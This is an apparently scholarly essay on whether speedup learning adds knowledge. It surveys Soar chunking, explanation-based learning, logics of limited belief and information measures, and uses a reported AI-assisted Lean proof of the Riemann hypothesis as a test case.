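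The first example is a large wheeled square, which is an instance of the concept GOOD. Soar lists every class to which each of the example's values belongs, and stores a rule that produces these lists whenever GOOD comes up. A definition of GOOD could take any one class from each list, so there are 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 possible definitions.

The second example, a large tracked ellipse, is also good. Soar removes every class that doesn't include the new object, namely "wheeled", "square", "regular" and "polygon". It cannot edit the rule it has stored, so chunking adds four more rules, each rejecting one class. The next time GOOD comes up, all five rules fire and produce the shorter lists.

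The third example, a large stationary rectangle, is not good. It fits the remaining lists for shape and size and differs only in mobility, so being stationary must disqualify it. Soar removes "any" from the mobility list because "any" would allow a stationary object to qualify. If the rectangle had differed in two attributes, Soar would have ignored it, because it could not have determined which attribute disqualified the rectangle.

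| Latest example | Mobility | Shape | Size | Definitions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large wheeled square: good | any, mobile, wheeled | any, polygon, regular, square | any, large | 24 |
| Large tracked ellipse: good | any, mobile | any | any, large | 4 |
| Large stationary rectangle: not good | mobile | any | any, large | 2 |

All three objects were large, so Soar cannot yet tell whether a good object has to be.

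Rosenbloom and Aasman call this nondeductive learning, which in Dietterich's scheme means that Soar makes an inductive leap. That label is open to question, because only 24 definitions remain after the first example, and if we assume Soar believes that one of them is right, every later deletion follows logically. This looks like the exception Grosof pointed out to Dietterich, in which a program chooses among finitely many rules. Either way, Soar has gained knowledge, because nothing in it implied beforehand that good objects are mobile.

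### Rules that Soar cannot read

Soar can run its rules but cannot examine them. This makes induction harder, because Soar has to examine its current definition of GOOD to revise it. It can do so only if some rule produces the definition as its action. Soar therefore stores "if the concept is GOOD, produce these lists" rather than "if an object is mobile, it is GOOD".

Chunking contributes nothing to the generality of what Soar learns here, because it generalizes only a rule's conditions and the definition of GOOD is in the action. The programmers supplied other rules that determine how to revise the lists, and chunking only stores the outcome. Rosenbloom and Aasman say this themselves.

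Soar also had trouble using its existing beliefs. Suppose these include that wheeled objects are fast, and that fast objects with a conic shape, such as a circle or an ellipse, are good. Given a wheeled circle, chunking can combine these beliefs into the rule that wheeled conic objects are good. But Soar cannot read that rule, so it cannot compare the rule's conditions with its lists.

Rosenbloom and Aasman avoided this problem by building a second explanation-based learner inside Soar, using rules stored as data that Soar could read. They gave it another example, a small wheeled circle that was good. The explanation of why the circle was good did not mention size, so Soar removed "large" from its list, which left the correct definition.

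However, this is a weak test of the second learner. Because the circle was small, Soar would have removed "large" without any explanation, just as it removed "polygon" when it saw the ellipse. A large wheeled circle would have been a better test, since Soar could then have learned only from the explanation that size does not matter.

The difficulty led Rosenbloom and Aasman to speculate that chunking and explanation-based learning, though similar, are distinct abilities. Chunking is automatic, and Soar's knowledge cannot change how it works. Explanation-based learning, as they used it for GOOD, is a deliberate process whose products Soar can read. They described chunking as a "generalized long-term caching mechanism", which is very close to Dietterich's description.

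### Reusing an explanation for a narrower concept

Dietterich had helped to show that explanation-based methods can yield new knowledge. *A Study of Explanation-Based Methods for Inductive Learning* (Flann and Dietterich, 1989) considers programs that prove an example belongs to a broad concept, then use the conditions of the proof to define a narrower one.

One such program is Michael Pazzani's OCCAM, which starts with a domain theory of coercion, or getting one's way by making a threat. In its example, a country threatens to stop selling an essential product to another country. OCCAM works out the conditions under which the threat would succeed and treats them as the definition of an economic sanction. The domain theory justifies classing anything that meets these conditions as coercion, but it doesn't imply that they are exactly the conditions for an economic sanction, so OCCAM has made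 an inductive leap.

A leap of this kind can easily go wrong, as Flann and Dietterich illustrate with cups. Their domain theory requires a cup to be graspable, and a small object is graspable if it has a handle or if it is cylindrical and made of an insulating material. Suppose a program has to learn some narrower kind of cup. If its only example is a plastic cup without a handle, its definition will require cups of this kind to be cylindrical and insulating. If its only example is a cup with a handle, its definition will require a handle. If it is given both cups and keeps only what their explanations share, its definition will require the cup to be graspable in one way or the other. With this domain theory, these methods can't produce any other definition.

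Flann and Dietterich's own method, induction over explanations, also begins with the part that the explanations share. It then uses the explanations to choose which details of the examples to compare, and keeps those that are the same in every example. Both cups in the illustration have plastic sides, so the method would include plastic sides in the definition, and would drop this condition if a later example had china sides.

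They tested the methods with Wyl2, a program that learns chess concepts such as the knight fork. The two older methods rarely found the correct definition, and their success depended heavily on how the programmers had written the domain theory. Induction over explanations avoided both problems, though it needed more examples.

Flann and Dietterich also found that LEX2, the program that learns rules for integration, assumes more than it proves. It proves that an operator will succeed on a certain class of integrals, and then treats that operator as the best one to use on them. This assumption explains why the program handles 0x² clumsily.

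LEAP, the circuit-design program, makes a similar leap when it prefers the expert's steps to others that are equally legal. Steier and colleagues compare its learning with that of a Soar program that solves simple equations. When the Soar program cannot decide which operation to apply, it asks the user for advice and builds chunks while checking that the advice is correct. Both programs learn by checking a person's suggestions. But the Soar program could have found a suitable operation by searching, so the advice only saves it time, whereas the expert's choices give LEAP new knowledge.

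Rosenbloom and Aasman concluded from such cases that explanation-based learning adds knowledge only when the system uses the learned rule differently from the domain theory behind it. OCCAM uses its rule to define a different concept, and Soar uses its rule for "gaf" as evidence that the string was on the list. The algebra program that learned from 6 = 3y uses its new rule to solve equations, as it did the old ones, so it gains only speed.

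### How much disagreement remains

Dietterich credited the new knowledge in the 1987 results to Soar's input, and still regarded chunking as caching. Without referring to chunking, he gave two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a system to learn at the knowledge level. The system has to receive input from its environment, and that input has to make it behave differently than it would have without the input or with a different one. Soar meets both conditions when it learns "gaf", because a list containing "kib" would have led it to recall "kib" instead.

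The Soar group made much the same distinction. Rosenbloom and colleagues say that any new operator Soar generates internally must already have been within reach of its search, so chunking merely caches it. An operator based on outside information may not have been within reach. For example, Soar has acquired the Eight Puzzle from a description in near-ordinary English and stored chunks that let it perform the task directly.

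The two sides therefore agree that chunking adds only speed in a system that receives nothing from outside, and that a system can gain knowledge from outside with chunking as its only learning mechanism. Much of the apparent dispute comes from using "chunking can learn" for both claims.

But "caching" is a misleading word for what happens to "gaf". If somebody deleted the chunk for sliding a tile in the Eight Puzzle, Soar could work out the move again. But if the list was gone and somebody deleted every rule Soar had learned about "gaf", Soar could not recompute the fact that "gaf" had been on the list. New perceptions displace old ones from Soar's working memory unless Soar attaches the old ones to something else, and only chunking can move them into long-term memory. The knowledge comes from the list, but Soar would soon lose it without chunking, so the Soar group was right to say that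 chunking can store new knowledge.

The developers' larger hypothesis, that chunking is sufficient for all learning, is harder to judge. Dietterich thought that Soar might need another simple mechanism to make inductive leaps. Rosenbloom and Aasman got Soar to learn GOOD without changing its architecture, which counts in favour of the hypothesis, but they wrote the rules for induction themselves, along with the table of which classes contain which. Rosenbloom and colleagues had already called the origin of such starting knowledge an open problem. For example, Soar needs the letters and the procedures for joining them before it can remember its first string. Rosenbloom's group suspected that some of this starting knowledge would have to be built into the architecture rather than learned.

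## The view that getting faster is a way of knowing more

Dietterich and the Soar group both judged a system's knowledge by what it could work out given unlimited time. By that standard, anyone who learns the rules of chess knows everything the world champion knows about which moves win. Dietterich raised this difficulty with his own account in 1986.

### The grandmaster's years of study

Dietterich concedes that ordinary people who have just heard the rules of chess "play miserably", and that the knowledge-level prediction that they will play perfectly fails totally.

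By the same reasoning, if a chess novice already knows perfect play, a grandmaster can't know more, and years of study are only symbol-level learning. Dietterich found this "very unsatisfying", since grandmasters certainly seem to know more than people who have merely learned the rules.

His remedy was to divide the grandmaster into two systems. One knows the rules and could in principle search every line of play to its end. The other is a large store of patterns for recognizing good and bad positions. Study adds patterns to the store but nothing to the searcher. Considered by itself, the store learns at the knowledge level, as the heuristics module of LEX does.

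This division lets us say something true about grandmasters, but it doesn't answer the complaint that a grandmaster, as a whole person, knows more than a novice. It also applies to almost anything, since a shop assistant's price card would count as learning when she fills it in. It therefore gives no reason to rank ten years of chess above a minute of arithmetic.

The objection doesn't apply to everything a grandmaster learns. The rules of chess don't imply that a certain rival plays endgames badly, so a player who discovers this has gained knowledge by any definition. But such facts can't be the main part of chess skill, because programs trained from the rules alone play better than any person.

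Newell had already faced a more general form of this difficulty, which philosophers call the problem of logical omniscience. If agents know whatever follows from what they know, then a child who has learned a few axioms knows every theorem they imply. Newell noted that philosophers had often considered equating knowledge with the closure of a set of axioms, but had always dropped the idea because counterexamples are easy to find.

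Newell kept it as an approximation, though a "radically incomplete" one. It is a good guide to whether a man can find his own bedroom or, if he knows arithmetic, add a column of figures, but a poor guide to whether he remembers a telephone number he has just looked up, or to what he knows about some new mathematical axioms after a short time with them. Newell admitted that an appeal to approximation can look like "a general purpose dodge", but he thought it legitimate here because symbol-level models, which describe how an agent searches for its conclusions, were available where the approximation failed.

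That is a fair defence of the knowledge level as a tool for predicting what agents will do. It helps Dietterich less, because he used the knowledge level to classify kinds of learning. The approximation fails when conclusions take a lot of work to reach, which is also when storing them makes a difference. We need another account of knowledge to say that the grandmaster as a whole knows more than the novice. Logicians, philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several.

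### Beliefs an agent holds and beliefs it could reach

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, distinguished an agent's explicit beliefs, which it actually holds, from its implicit beliefs, which include everything that follows from them. The usual logic of belief, which the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka began, describes an agent by the set of possible worlds compatible with what it believes. The agent believes whatever is true in all those worlds. Logical truths hold in every possible world, so in this logic every agent believes every logical truth.

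Levesque kept possible worlds for implicit belief but used situations for explicit belief. A situation can support the truth of a sentence, its falsity, both or neither. An agent explicitly believes a sentence if every situation it considers possible supports the sentence's truth. Somebody who has never thought about the weather in Canberra need not believe that it is either raining there or not, because some of the situations she considers possible leave Canberra out. She can also believe that it is Sunday, and that either it isn't Sunday or the shop is shut, without believing that the shop is shut. This is because she may consider possible a situation that supports both "it is Sunday" and "it isn't Sunday", which makes both of her beliefs true in it, but leaves the shop out.

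This avoids omniscience, but it oddly implies that people who fail to combine two beliefs are entertaining a contradiction. Few of them are, and usually they just haven't yet worked out what the beliefs imply together.

Fagin and Halpern's *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985) offers several logics in which agents are not omniscient. One extends Levesque's logic to groups of agents with beliefs about each other's beliefs. Another adds a notion of awareness. Each agent has a list of the sentences it is aware of, and it explicitly believes those sentences on the list that it implicitly believes. The logic restricts the list very little, so a user can fit the list to the agent, for example by listing the sentences that use only concepts the agent has.

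In his 1990 review, Dietterich suggests two ways to define a program's explicit beliefs. They could be the beliefs it has stored in a database, or those it can compute within a fixed time. Under either definition, the program learns whenever it gains an explicit belief, so storing a derived result can count as learning.

Whether a speedup adds knowledge depends on how many steps of derivation we allow. The algebra program needed nine steps to solve an equation like 20 = 4y, and after storing its rule it needs one. If we say that the program explicitly believes whatever it can derive in five steps, then it came to believe that y = 20/4 is the solution only after storing the rule. The same is true for every other equation of that form, so one stored rule gave it infinitely many new beliefs. If we set the limit at ten steps, it believed all of this from the start, and the rule added nothing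 to what it knows about these equations.

Sometimes the task sets the limit, as the clock does in a chess tournament. In the time allowed, the grandmaster can then settle more questions about a position than the novice, which is the result Dietterich wanted. For other tasks, the choice of limit looks arbitrary. A limit in seconds also has the strange consequence that a program gains beliefs when its owner buys a faster computer.

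### Whether a deduction informs

Hintikka approached the problem through the theory of information. In the 1950s, Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap had measured the information in a sentence by the possibilities it rules out. The conclusion of a valid deduction rules out no possibility that the premises left open, so by this measure it adds no information to them. Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction".

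His alternative, set out in *Logic, Language-Games and Information* (1973), depends on how many individuals a reasoner considers in relation to each other. "Everyone has a parent" involves two, a person and a parent. Given a limit on that number and a fixed vocabulary, we can list finitely many descriptions that cover every way the world might look to someone reasoning within that limit. A sentence rules out some of these descriptions and leaves the others open.

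Some of the descriptions are contradictory, however, and the contradiction may be hidden. A description can look possible when we consider two individuals at a time but prove impossible when we consider three. No general procedure can determine in advance how many individuals we'd have to consider together to expose every contradiction.

Hintikka therefore defined surface information, which is calculated over every description not yet shown to be contradictory, and depth information, which is calculated over only the descriptions that really are possible. As a reasoner considers more individuals, some apparent possibilities are ruled out, and the surface information in the premises can grow. It approaches the depth information, which stays the same.

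Knowledge in Dietterich's sense, which he also described as a set of possible worlds, corresponds to Hintikka's depth information. By Hintikka's account, a system does learn something when it derives a result that exposes a hidden impossibility, but storing the result only preserves that gain. A shop assistant who has done a sum a hundred times gets no new surface information from a card that saves her from repeating it.

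Sequoiah-Grayson (2008), in *The Scandal of Deduction*, objected that Hintikka's measure applies to too few deductions. It assigns no information to deductions in propositional logic, which deals only with "and", "or", "not" and "if", even though some of them are extremely hard. D'Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The Enduring Scandal of Deduction*, proposed a measure for propositional deductions, based on the temporary suppositions a reasoner has to make. For example, we may be told that the shop is shut if it is Sunday, and also shut if it isn't. To conclude that it is shut, we have to suppose first that it is Sunday and then that it isn't, although we were told neither. On their measure, a deduction is more informative the more deeply it has to nest such suppositions.

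The algebra program introduces no assumptions during its deduction. Each of the nine steps applies a rule to something the program already has, so the deduction would probably contain no new information by D'Agostino and Floridi's measure. The two philosophers think deduction can be informative, but they would agree with Dietterich about the kind of example he uses.

### Odds on unproved sentences

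Standard probability theory also assumes omniscience, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. Yet if nobody has computed some remote digit of π, it is sensible to give a probability of one in ten to the digit being a 7. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues developed a theory of such probabilities in *Logical Induction* (2016).

Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a market in which a share in a sentence pays a dollar if the sentence is true, so its price can serve as a probability. Each day a theorem prover outputs more results. The traders are computer programs that run reasonably quickly. A way of setting the prices counts as a logical inductor if no such trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss. Garrabrant and colleagues show that an algorithm can set prices that meet this condition.

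A sentence's price goes to 1 once the prover has proved it. Prices can also rise well before a proof arrives. Suppose a quick program writes out an endless series of theorems whose proofs grow so fast that the prover falls further and further behind. If the market kept selling these sentences cheaply, a trader could get rich by buying them all and waiting for the proofs. The market must therefore learn to price each new theorem near 1 at about the time the program writes it out.

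When such a system derives a result, the price of that sentence changes, and the result also serves as evidence about unproved sentences. A grandmaster makes a similar judgment when she puts White's chances at 90% in a position she has not worked out. By Dietterich's test, the system would still have gained no knowledge, because the prover's results all follow from its axioms. Given unlimited time, the market would therefore settle on the same final prices however long it had already been running.

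The theory's guarantees are about the long run, with no useful bound on how long that is, so we can infer little from them about any particular date. The algorithm that Garrabrant and colleagues constructed is also far too slow to use.

### What a limited observer can use

In Claude Shannon's theory of information, no amount of processing can increase the information that a record carries about something else. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information under Computational Constraints*, showed that this changes once we limit what the observer can do with the record. They start from a set V of prediction methods that the observer is able to use, and define the usable information that X carries about Y as

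*I*<sub>V</sub>(X → Y) = *H*<sub>V</sub>(Y) − *H*<sub>V</sub>(Y | X).

The first term on the right is the observer's average surprise at Y, in bits, when predicting Y with the best method in V but without seeing X. The second is the same quantity when the observer can see X. If V contains every possible method, the formula gives Shannon's measure.

A small example shows how the two measures can differ. Someone tosses four coins and writes 1 for each head and 0 for each tail. Y is whether the number of heads is odd. The four digits determine Y, so by Shannon's measure they carry one bit about it. Now suppose the observer can read only one digit. Whichever digit it reads, odd and even remain equally likely. Its surprise is one bit both before and after it looks, so the usable information is zero.

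Then someone who can count adds a fifth digit, which is 1 if the number of heads is odd. The observer reads that digit and predicts Y with certainty. The usable information rises from zero to one bit, while Shannon's measure stays the same because the fifth digit follows from the other four. Like a chunk, the fifth digit is a stored result, and here storing it adds a definite amount of usable information. That amount depends on the observer, since one who could read all four digits and count the heads would gain nothing from the fifth.

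Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, proposed a related measure of how much structure a limited observer can learn from data. They consider all the programs that can predict the data within a fixed running time, and choose the one with the smallest total of its own length plus the number of bits needed to encode the data using its predictions. The length of that program is the data's epiplexity. The remaining bits in the total are what the observer has to treat as noise.

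A pseudorandom number generator is a short program whose output looks random to anyone without enormous computing power, so for a limited observer it is nearly all noise and has little epiplexity. Chess seems to be the opposite case. The rules fit on a page and determine how good every move is, but a program that picks strong moves quickly has to contain much more than the rules. Records of strong play can therefore have high epiplexity for an observer with no time to search.

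This kind of knowledge is closer than explicit belief to what people admire in a grandmaster. A table of answers to unrelated questions that come up once each takes about as many bits to store as it saves, so the best program leaves it out. The best program does include a pattern that helps in thousands of positions. Storing a derived result therefore adds knowledge only if the result is useful more than once and the observer could not have worked it out in the time allowed.

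### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI model. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line, apart from one well-understood family. This limits how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing.

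Alpöge released the proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the statement and the proof are correct. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports checking it himself on computers at the University of Waterloo. The proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms, and a second, independently written checker found no errors in the 1,484,729 declarations behind it.

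We therefore know that the Riemann hypothesis is in the deductive closure of Lean's axioms. A simple program that listed every possible Lean proof in order of length and checked each one would eventually prove it. By Dietterich's test, that program knows the hypothesis before it starts, and so does any system that would carry out such a search given enough time. If Claude is such a system, then by the same test it learned nothing by finding the proof, and the proof has the same status as the rule the algebra program derived from 6 = 3y.

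Alpöge's part in the work doesn't change this. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a report that Alpöge guided Claude through months of repeated attempts. His guidance came from outside the program, but an exhaustive search could have done without it. It saved time, like the advice that Soar requested when solving equations.

This is the chess objection applied to a more important case. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities*, published in August 2026, recounts that a staff member challenged Claude to attempt the Riemann hypothesis. Claude failed, but it did prove that a larger fraction of the zeros satisfy the hypothesis than anyone had proved before. By the test of unlimited time, nobody came to know anything about the zeta function between August and November.

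The other accounts all imply that something changed, but they differ on what. Everyone who accepts the proof now explicitly believes the hypothesis. A logical inductor would likely have assigned it a high probability already, since mathematicians had checked trillions of zeros and found every one on the line, so the proof would have raised that probability only a little. The gain is larger for someone trying to prove further theorems, because many results in number theory assume the hypothesis, and mathematicians can now drop that assumption.

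The case also shows how hard Dietterich's test can be to apply. He thought that someone who reads a program's code can often tell whether more time would change what it does. Before November, nobody could have told this about the search through Lean proofs, because an observer would have had to settle the Riemann hypothesis to find out whether the program knew it. A true statement may have no proof from a given set of axioms, in which case the search would have gone on forever.

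So far most mathematicians know only that the theorem is true. Torres points out that the checks confirm that the code proves the statement but do not explain the proof. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true". Rubinstein has drafted a 265-page guide to the argument with the help of several AI models, but it still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove outright.

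A mathematician who trusts Lean's check of a proof without studying the argument has something like a cache entry, an answer to one question. If she understood the argument, she might use its ideas on other problems, as the algebra program uses its rule on equations it has never seen. McBurnett also quotes Terence Tao's argument that mathematicians should give less weight to being first with a proof and more to "proof digestion". The facts that digestion brings out were in the closure of the axioms too. Anyone who thinks digestion adds to mathematical knowledge must therefore reject the test of unlimited time, at least for mathematics.

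### What the wider definition loses

Dietterich answered this in his 1990 review. If gaining new explicit beliefs is enough for learning, then a program learns whenever an ordinary compiler translates it into faster code. Worse, the definition does not distinguish between becoming more efficient and acquiring a new rule from examples.

His own example of acquiring a rule shows why the distinction matters. An agent knows that a poker hand with three jacks beats one with only two queens, and that three tens beat two eights. It leaps to the conclusion that any hand with three cards of one rank beats any hand with at most two cards of another. We can add a second agent that has the official ranking of hands and works out from it which hands three of a kind will beat. Both agents gain a new explicit belief that lets them answer questions quickly.

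Only the first agent took a risk, and its conclusion was wrong. A flush (five cards of one suit) beats three of a kind without needing even a pair. The second agent could have made this mistake only by misreading the ranking or reasoning incorrectly. If we record both cases simply as new beliefs, we can no longer tell which one to check against the world.

The same applies to usable information. A shop assistant who computes the price of eleven apples may gain as many bits as one who walks down the street to read a rival's price, even though the first could have worked out her answer with a pencil at any time, while the second had to go and look.

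This objection succeeds against anyone who replaces the old definition of learning entirely, but not against Levesque or Fagin and Halpern, whose logics include both implicit and explicit belief. In these logics, we can say that the second poker agent gained only explicit beliefs, while the first gained both kinds. Hintikka's pair of measures allows the same comparison, as does using usable information alongside Shannon information. In each case, the measure that ignores computing time plays the same role as Dietterich's knowledge level.

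Once both measures are in use, it matters much less which one deserves the word "knowledge". Dietterich's measure identifies gains that no amount of thinking could have produced, but it gives a score of zero to both the rule for 6 = 3y and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The measures for limited reasoners distinguish between those two, so they are better for assessing how much a system has got out of what it already had. They cannot show whether it needed outside information. For example, Claude could work on the zeta function without such information, but it could not learn what the rival shop charges for apples by proving theorems.

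## How much speed compilation can add

If compilation gives a system only speed, its value depends on how much faster the system becomes. The algebra program went from nine steps to one, a useful but modest gain. Some programs have sped up enough to solve problems that would previously have taken too long, while others have become slower.

### Moving the test into the generator

In *The Test Incorporation Hypothesis and the Weak Methods*, Dietterich and James Bennett of the software company Teknowledge develop a general account of speedups. They start from the crudest program that could solve a given problem. It has a generator, which proposes candidate solutions, and a test, which recognizes a correct one. They improve it by test incorporation, which means changing the generator so that every candidate it proposes already satisfies part of the test.

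Dietterich uses sorting as an example. To put ten different numbers in ascending order, the crude program generates orderings of the list and tests each one. There are 10 × 9 × … × 1 = 3,628,800 orderings, and only one is right. Part of the test is that the smallest number must come first, so the program could find that number, put it at the front, and generate only the orderings of the other nine. It could then do the same with the second smallest, and so on.

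| Numbers the generator puts in place | Comparisons needed to place them | Orderings left to test |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 3,628,800 |
| smallest | 9 | 362,880 |
| two smallest | 17 | 40,320 |
| three smallest | 24 | 5,040 |
| nine smallest | 45 | 1 |

By the last row, the generator produces only the correct ordering, so the program no longer needs a test. The result is selection sort. At the knowledge level, it is the same program as the crude one, since both would sort any list correctly given enough time.

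Some methods need fewer comparisons than selection sort, but any method that relies on comparing pairs needs at least 22 comparisons for some lists of ten. Each comparison has two possible outcomes, so 21 comparisons can distinguish at most 2<sup>21</sup> = 2,097,152 orderings, and ten items have 3,628,800. How much a program can gain depends on how far its present method is from the best possible one.

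For some problems, the crude method of trying candidates until one works is already the best. Bennett and Dietterich give the example of a well-designed combination safe, which can be opened only by trying combinations because the test is inside the safe, where the person turning the dial can't analyse it.

Bennett and Dietterich hoped to show that every problem-solving method is a crude generator and test improved in this way. They derived several standard search methods, but sometimes had to reformulate the test without changing the generator, so the hypothesis failed in its strict form. They still thought it was a good foundation for a general theory. They described chunking as a simple case, because what Soar works out in a subgoal changes which actions it generates later.

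The extra speed makes a program less general. A program that solves x + 3 = 10 by trying whole numbers can solve a different equation if somebody changes the test. Once algebra has turned the test into a generator that produces only 7, the program is as fast as it can be but useless for equations with other solutions.

Part of the test may also become known only after a program has started. Dendral, which worked out the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, first analysed the spectrum for constraints. If it found that the molecule could not contain an NH<sub>3</sub> group, its generator left out every structure with one. Dietterich and Bennett, in *The Test Incorporation Theory of Problem Solving*, therefore treat test incorporation both as a way to optimize a program before it runs and as a way for a running program to solve problems.

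### Constant factors and growth rates

Twenty numbers have about 2.4 × 10<sup>18</sup> orderings. A computer that tested a billion of them a second would need 77 years to test them all, while selection sort would need only 190 comparisons to sort the list. A computer 1,000 times faster could test every ordering in four weeks, but adding two more numbers to the list would multiply the orderings by 21 × 22 = 462 and raise the time to about 36 years.

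The new computer speeds up the crude program by the same factor for long lists as for short ones. The work selection sort does increases more slowly with the length of the list than the crude program's does, so its advantage keeps growing as lists get longer.

The same arithmetic applies to search. A chess position has about 35 legal moves, so a program that looks *d* moves ahead, counting each side's moves separately, must consider about 35<sup>*d*</sup> lines of play. Running 1,000 times faster lets it look only about two moves further, since 35 × 35 = 1,225. Standard pruning methods can roughly double this gain, but it is still small for such a large speedup.

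Suppose instead that the program learned rules that picked out six plausible moves in each position. Looking six moves ahead, it would consider 46,656 lines instead of 1.8 billion, about 39,000 times fewer. Looking eight moves ahead, it would consider 1.3 million times fewer. These figures assume that applying the rules takes no time and that the best move is always among the six, and neither assumption is likely to be quite true.

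### Taking the search out of a puzzle

Richard Korf went further in *Macro-Operators* (1985) and eliminated search from solving some puzzles by using macro-operators, which are stored sequences of moves that a program applies as a unit.

In the Eight Puzzle, Korf's program puts the gap and the tiles in place in a fixed order. For each piece and each cell it might occupy, the program stores a sequence of moves that brings the piece to its proper cell. The sequence may disturb the pieces already in place, but it must put them back by the end.

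The gap can be in any of nine cells, one of which is correct, so the program needs eight macros to place it. The first tile can then be in any of the eight remaining cells, so the program needs seven macros for that tile, six for the next, and so on. Once six tiles are in place, the last two must also be right, because no series of legal moves can swap them alone. The program therefore needs 8 + 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 = 35 macros. With these it can solve the puzzle from any of 9 × 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 = 181,440 positions by looking up at most seven macros. For Rubik's Cube, which has about 4.3 × 10<sup>19</sup> positions, Korf needed 238 macros.

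The number of macros grows so much more slowly than the number of positions because it is the sum of the possibilities for each piece, while the number of positions is their product. This works only if the pieces can be ordered so that what a move does to each piece depends only on where that piece and the earlier ones are. Nobody has found such an order for chess. In a sliding-tile puzzle, whether a tile slides depends on its own cell and the gap's, so the gap has to come first.

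Korf's method also has drawbacks. The program must search for the macros beforehand, although only once for each puzzle. Its solutions are usually longer than the shortest possible ones because it deals with one piece at a time and keeps restoring the pieces it has disturbed.

### When rules cost more than they save

A program that stores rules must spend time checking whether each one applies. Steven Minton, who built a learning component for the planning program Prodigy, accounted for this by defining a rule's utility as the average time it saves when it applies, multiplied by how often it applies, minus the average time spent checking it. Suppose a rule saves 200 milliseconds whenever it applies, but applies on only one check in 50. It saves an average of four milliseconds per check, so if each check takes five, the program would run faster without it.

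Prodigy searches for a plan by choosing which goal to work on, which operator to use, and which objects to use it on. Minton's component explained why some of these choices succeeded or failed, then stored rules for making them. It monitored each rule and discarded those that took more time to use than they seemed to save. *Book Review* (Zito-Wolf, 1991), which assesses Minton's 1988 book about this work, reports that Prodigy typically kept only about 20% of its rules.

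Minton tested Prodigy on stacking blocks, guiding a robot through rooms and scheduling jobs in a workshop. With the rules it kept, Prodigy solved problems two to three times as fast as before, close to the speedup from hand-written rules. The monitoring was critical to this result, as was a step that simplified each new rule to make it faster to check.

Zito-Wolf thought the result should have been better, because control rules reduce the number of choices at each point and so their benefit should grow exponentially with problem size. Minton's data didn't clearly show this. If Prodigy gained only a constant factor, the gain was small, just as a chess program that ran three times as fast could look less than a third of a move further ahead.

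Most of Prodigy's useful rules came from explaining failures. Etzioni (1990) argued in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works* that the method depends on finding nonrecursive explanations, which don't repeat the same reasoning. Suppose a planner tries to pick up a block with another block on top. It can explain the failure in one step, and the resulting rule applies to towers of any height. If it explains how it dismantled a tower of four blocks, it repeats the same reasoning for each block, and the resulting rule may fit only towers of four. Etzioni also predicted that a program called STATIC, which analyses the planner's operators without examples, could match Prodigy's performance in some cases.

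Even with Minton's monitoring, learning could make Prodigy much worse. Gratch and DeJong (1992) identified two reasons in *COMPOSER*. Prodigy estimated how much time a rule saved from a single example, which might not be typical. It also evaluated each rule as though the others did not exist. If two rules would each avoid the same ten seconds of useless search, having both saves only ten seconds, but the planner has to spend time checking both.

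The program COMPOSER tests a new rule before adopting it. While the planner solves training problems without the rule, COMPOSER records when the rule would have applied, how much search it would have avoided and how long it took to check whether the rule applied. It adopts the rule only when these statistics indicate that a benefit is sufficiently likely. It then discards its statistics on the remaining candidate rules, because the new rule may have changed how useful they are.

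Gratch and DeJong compared methods of choosing rules in three problem domains. They trained on 100 problems, tested on 100 more and averaged the results of eight trials. In one domain, the planner took 346 seconds to solve the test problems without any learned rules and more than 6,000 seconds with the rules that Prodigy's own analysis chose. A method that accepted only rules with nonrecursive explanations did about as badly. COMPOSER rejected every rule in that domain, so the planner stayed as fast as before. In the other two domains, it found rules that helped.

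These results make the average speedup from Minton's experiments a poor guide to what a new domain would yield. Segre, Elkan and Russell (1991), in *A Critical Look at Experimental Evaluations of EBL*, also found problems with the design of such experiments. Experimenters often stopped the planner if it took too long on a problem, and their choice of time limit could bias the result. Suppose learning cuts the time for a problem from 10,000 seconds to 100. With a limit of 100 seconds, the planner appears to take 100 seconds both before and after learning, so the data show no improvement. A limit can also hide how much a learned rule has slowed the planner down.

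Learned rules may also reduce the quality of solutions. Tambe and Rosenbloom, in *On the Masking Effect*, describe how a program can use a solution supplied by a stored rule and miss a better one it would otherwise have found. For instance, a route planner might store the route from a house to a station, then reuse it for a trip from the house to a shop beside the station, even though there is a shorter route to the shop. If the planner would have found the shorter route without the rule, the rule has worsened its solution as well as changing its speed, which doesn't fit Dietterich's description of symbol-level learning as improvement that preserves correctness.

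### How a rule can make an easy task hard

In Prodigy's worst domain, learned rules made it many times slower. Milind Tambe and Newell showed in 1988 that learned rules can also make running time grow faster as problems get larger. Dietterich explains this with the task of checking whether a network has a path from one point to another.

In a hypothetical network, 60 towns are arranged in 20 columns of three, with a one-way road from each town to every town in the next column. A program can check whether a traveller can get from a given town in the first column to a given town in the last by marking each town it reaches, so that it never examines the same road twice. The network has 171 roads, so this takes at most 171 steps. In general, the time such methods need grows no faster than a small power of the number of towns.

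Now suppose the program learns from its first success by storing a rule that amounts to "if a road leads from A to B, and another from B to C, and so on up to T, then there is a path from A to T". The next question specifies A and T but leaves the 18 towns between them blank. Each blank can be any of three towns, so there are 3<sup>18</sup> = 387,420,489 ways to fill them, and Soar's method of matching rules finds all of them.

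A cleverer matcher would avoid the trouble with this particular rule. But the program stores whatever part of the network connected the two points, and matching an arbitrary pattern against a larger network is an NP-complete problem, for which every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. By saving its results, the program has replaced an easy search through roads with a hard search through ways to apply a rule.

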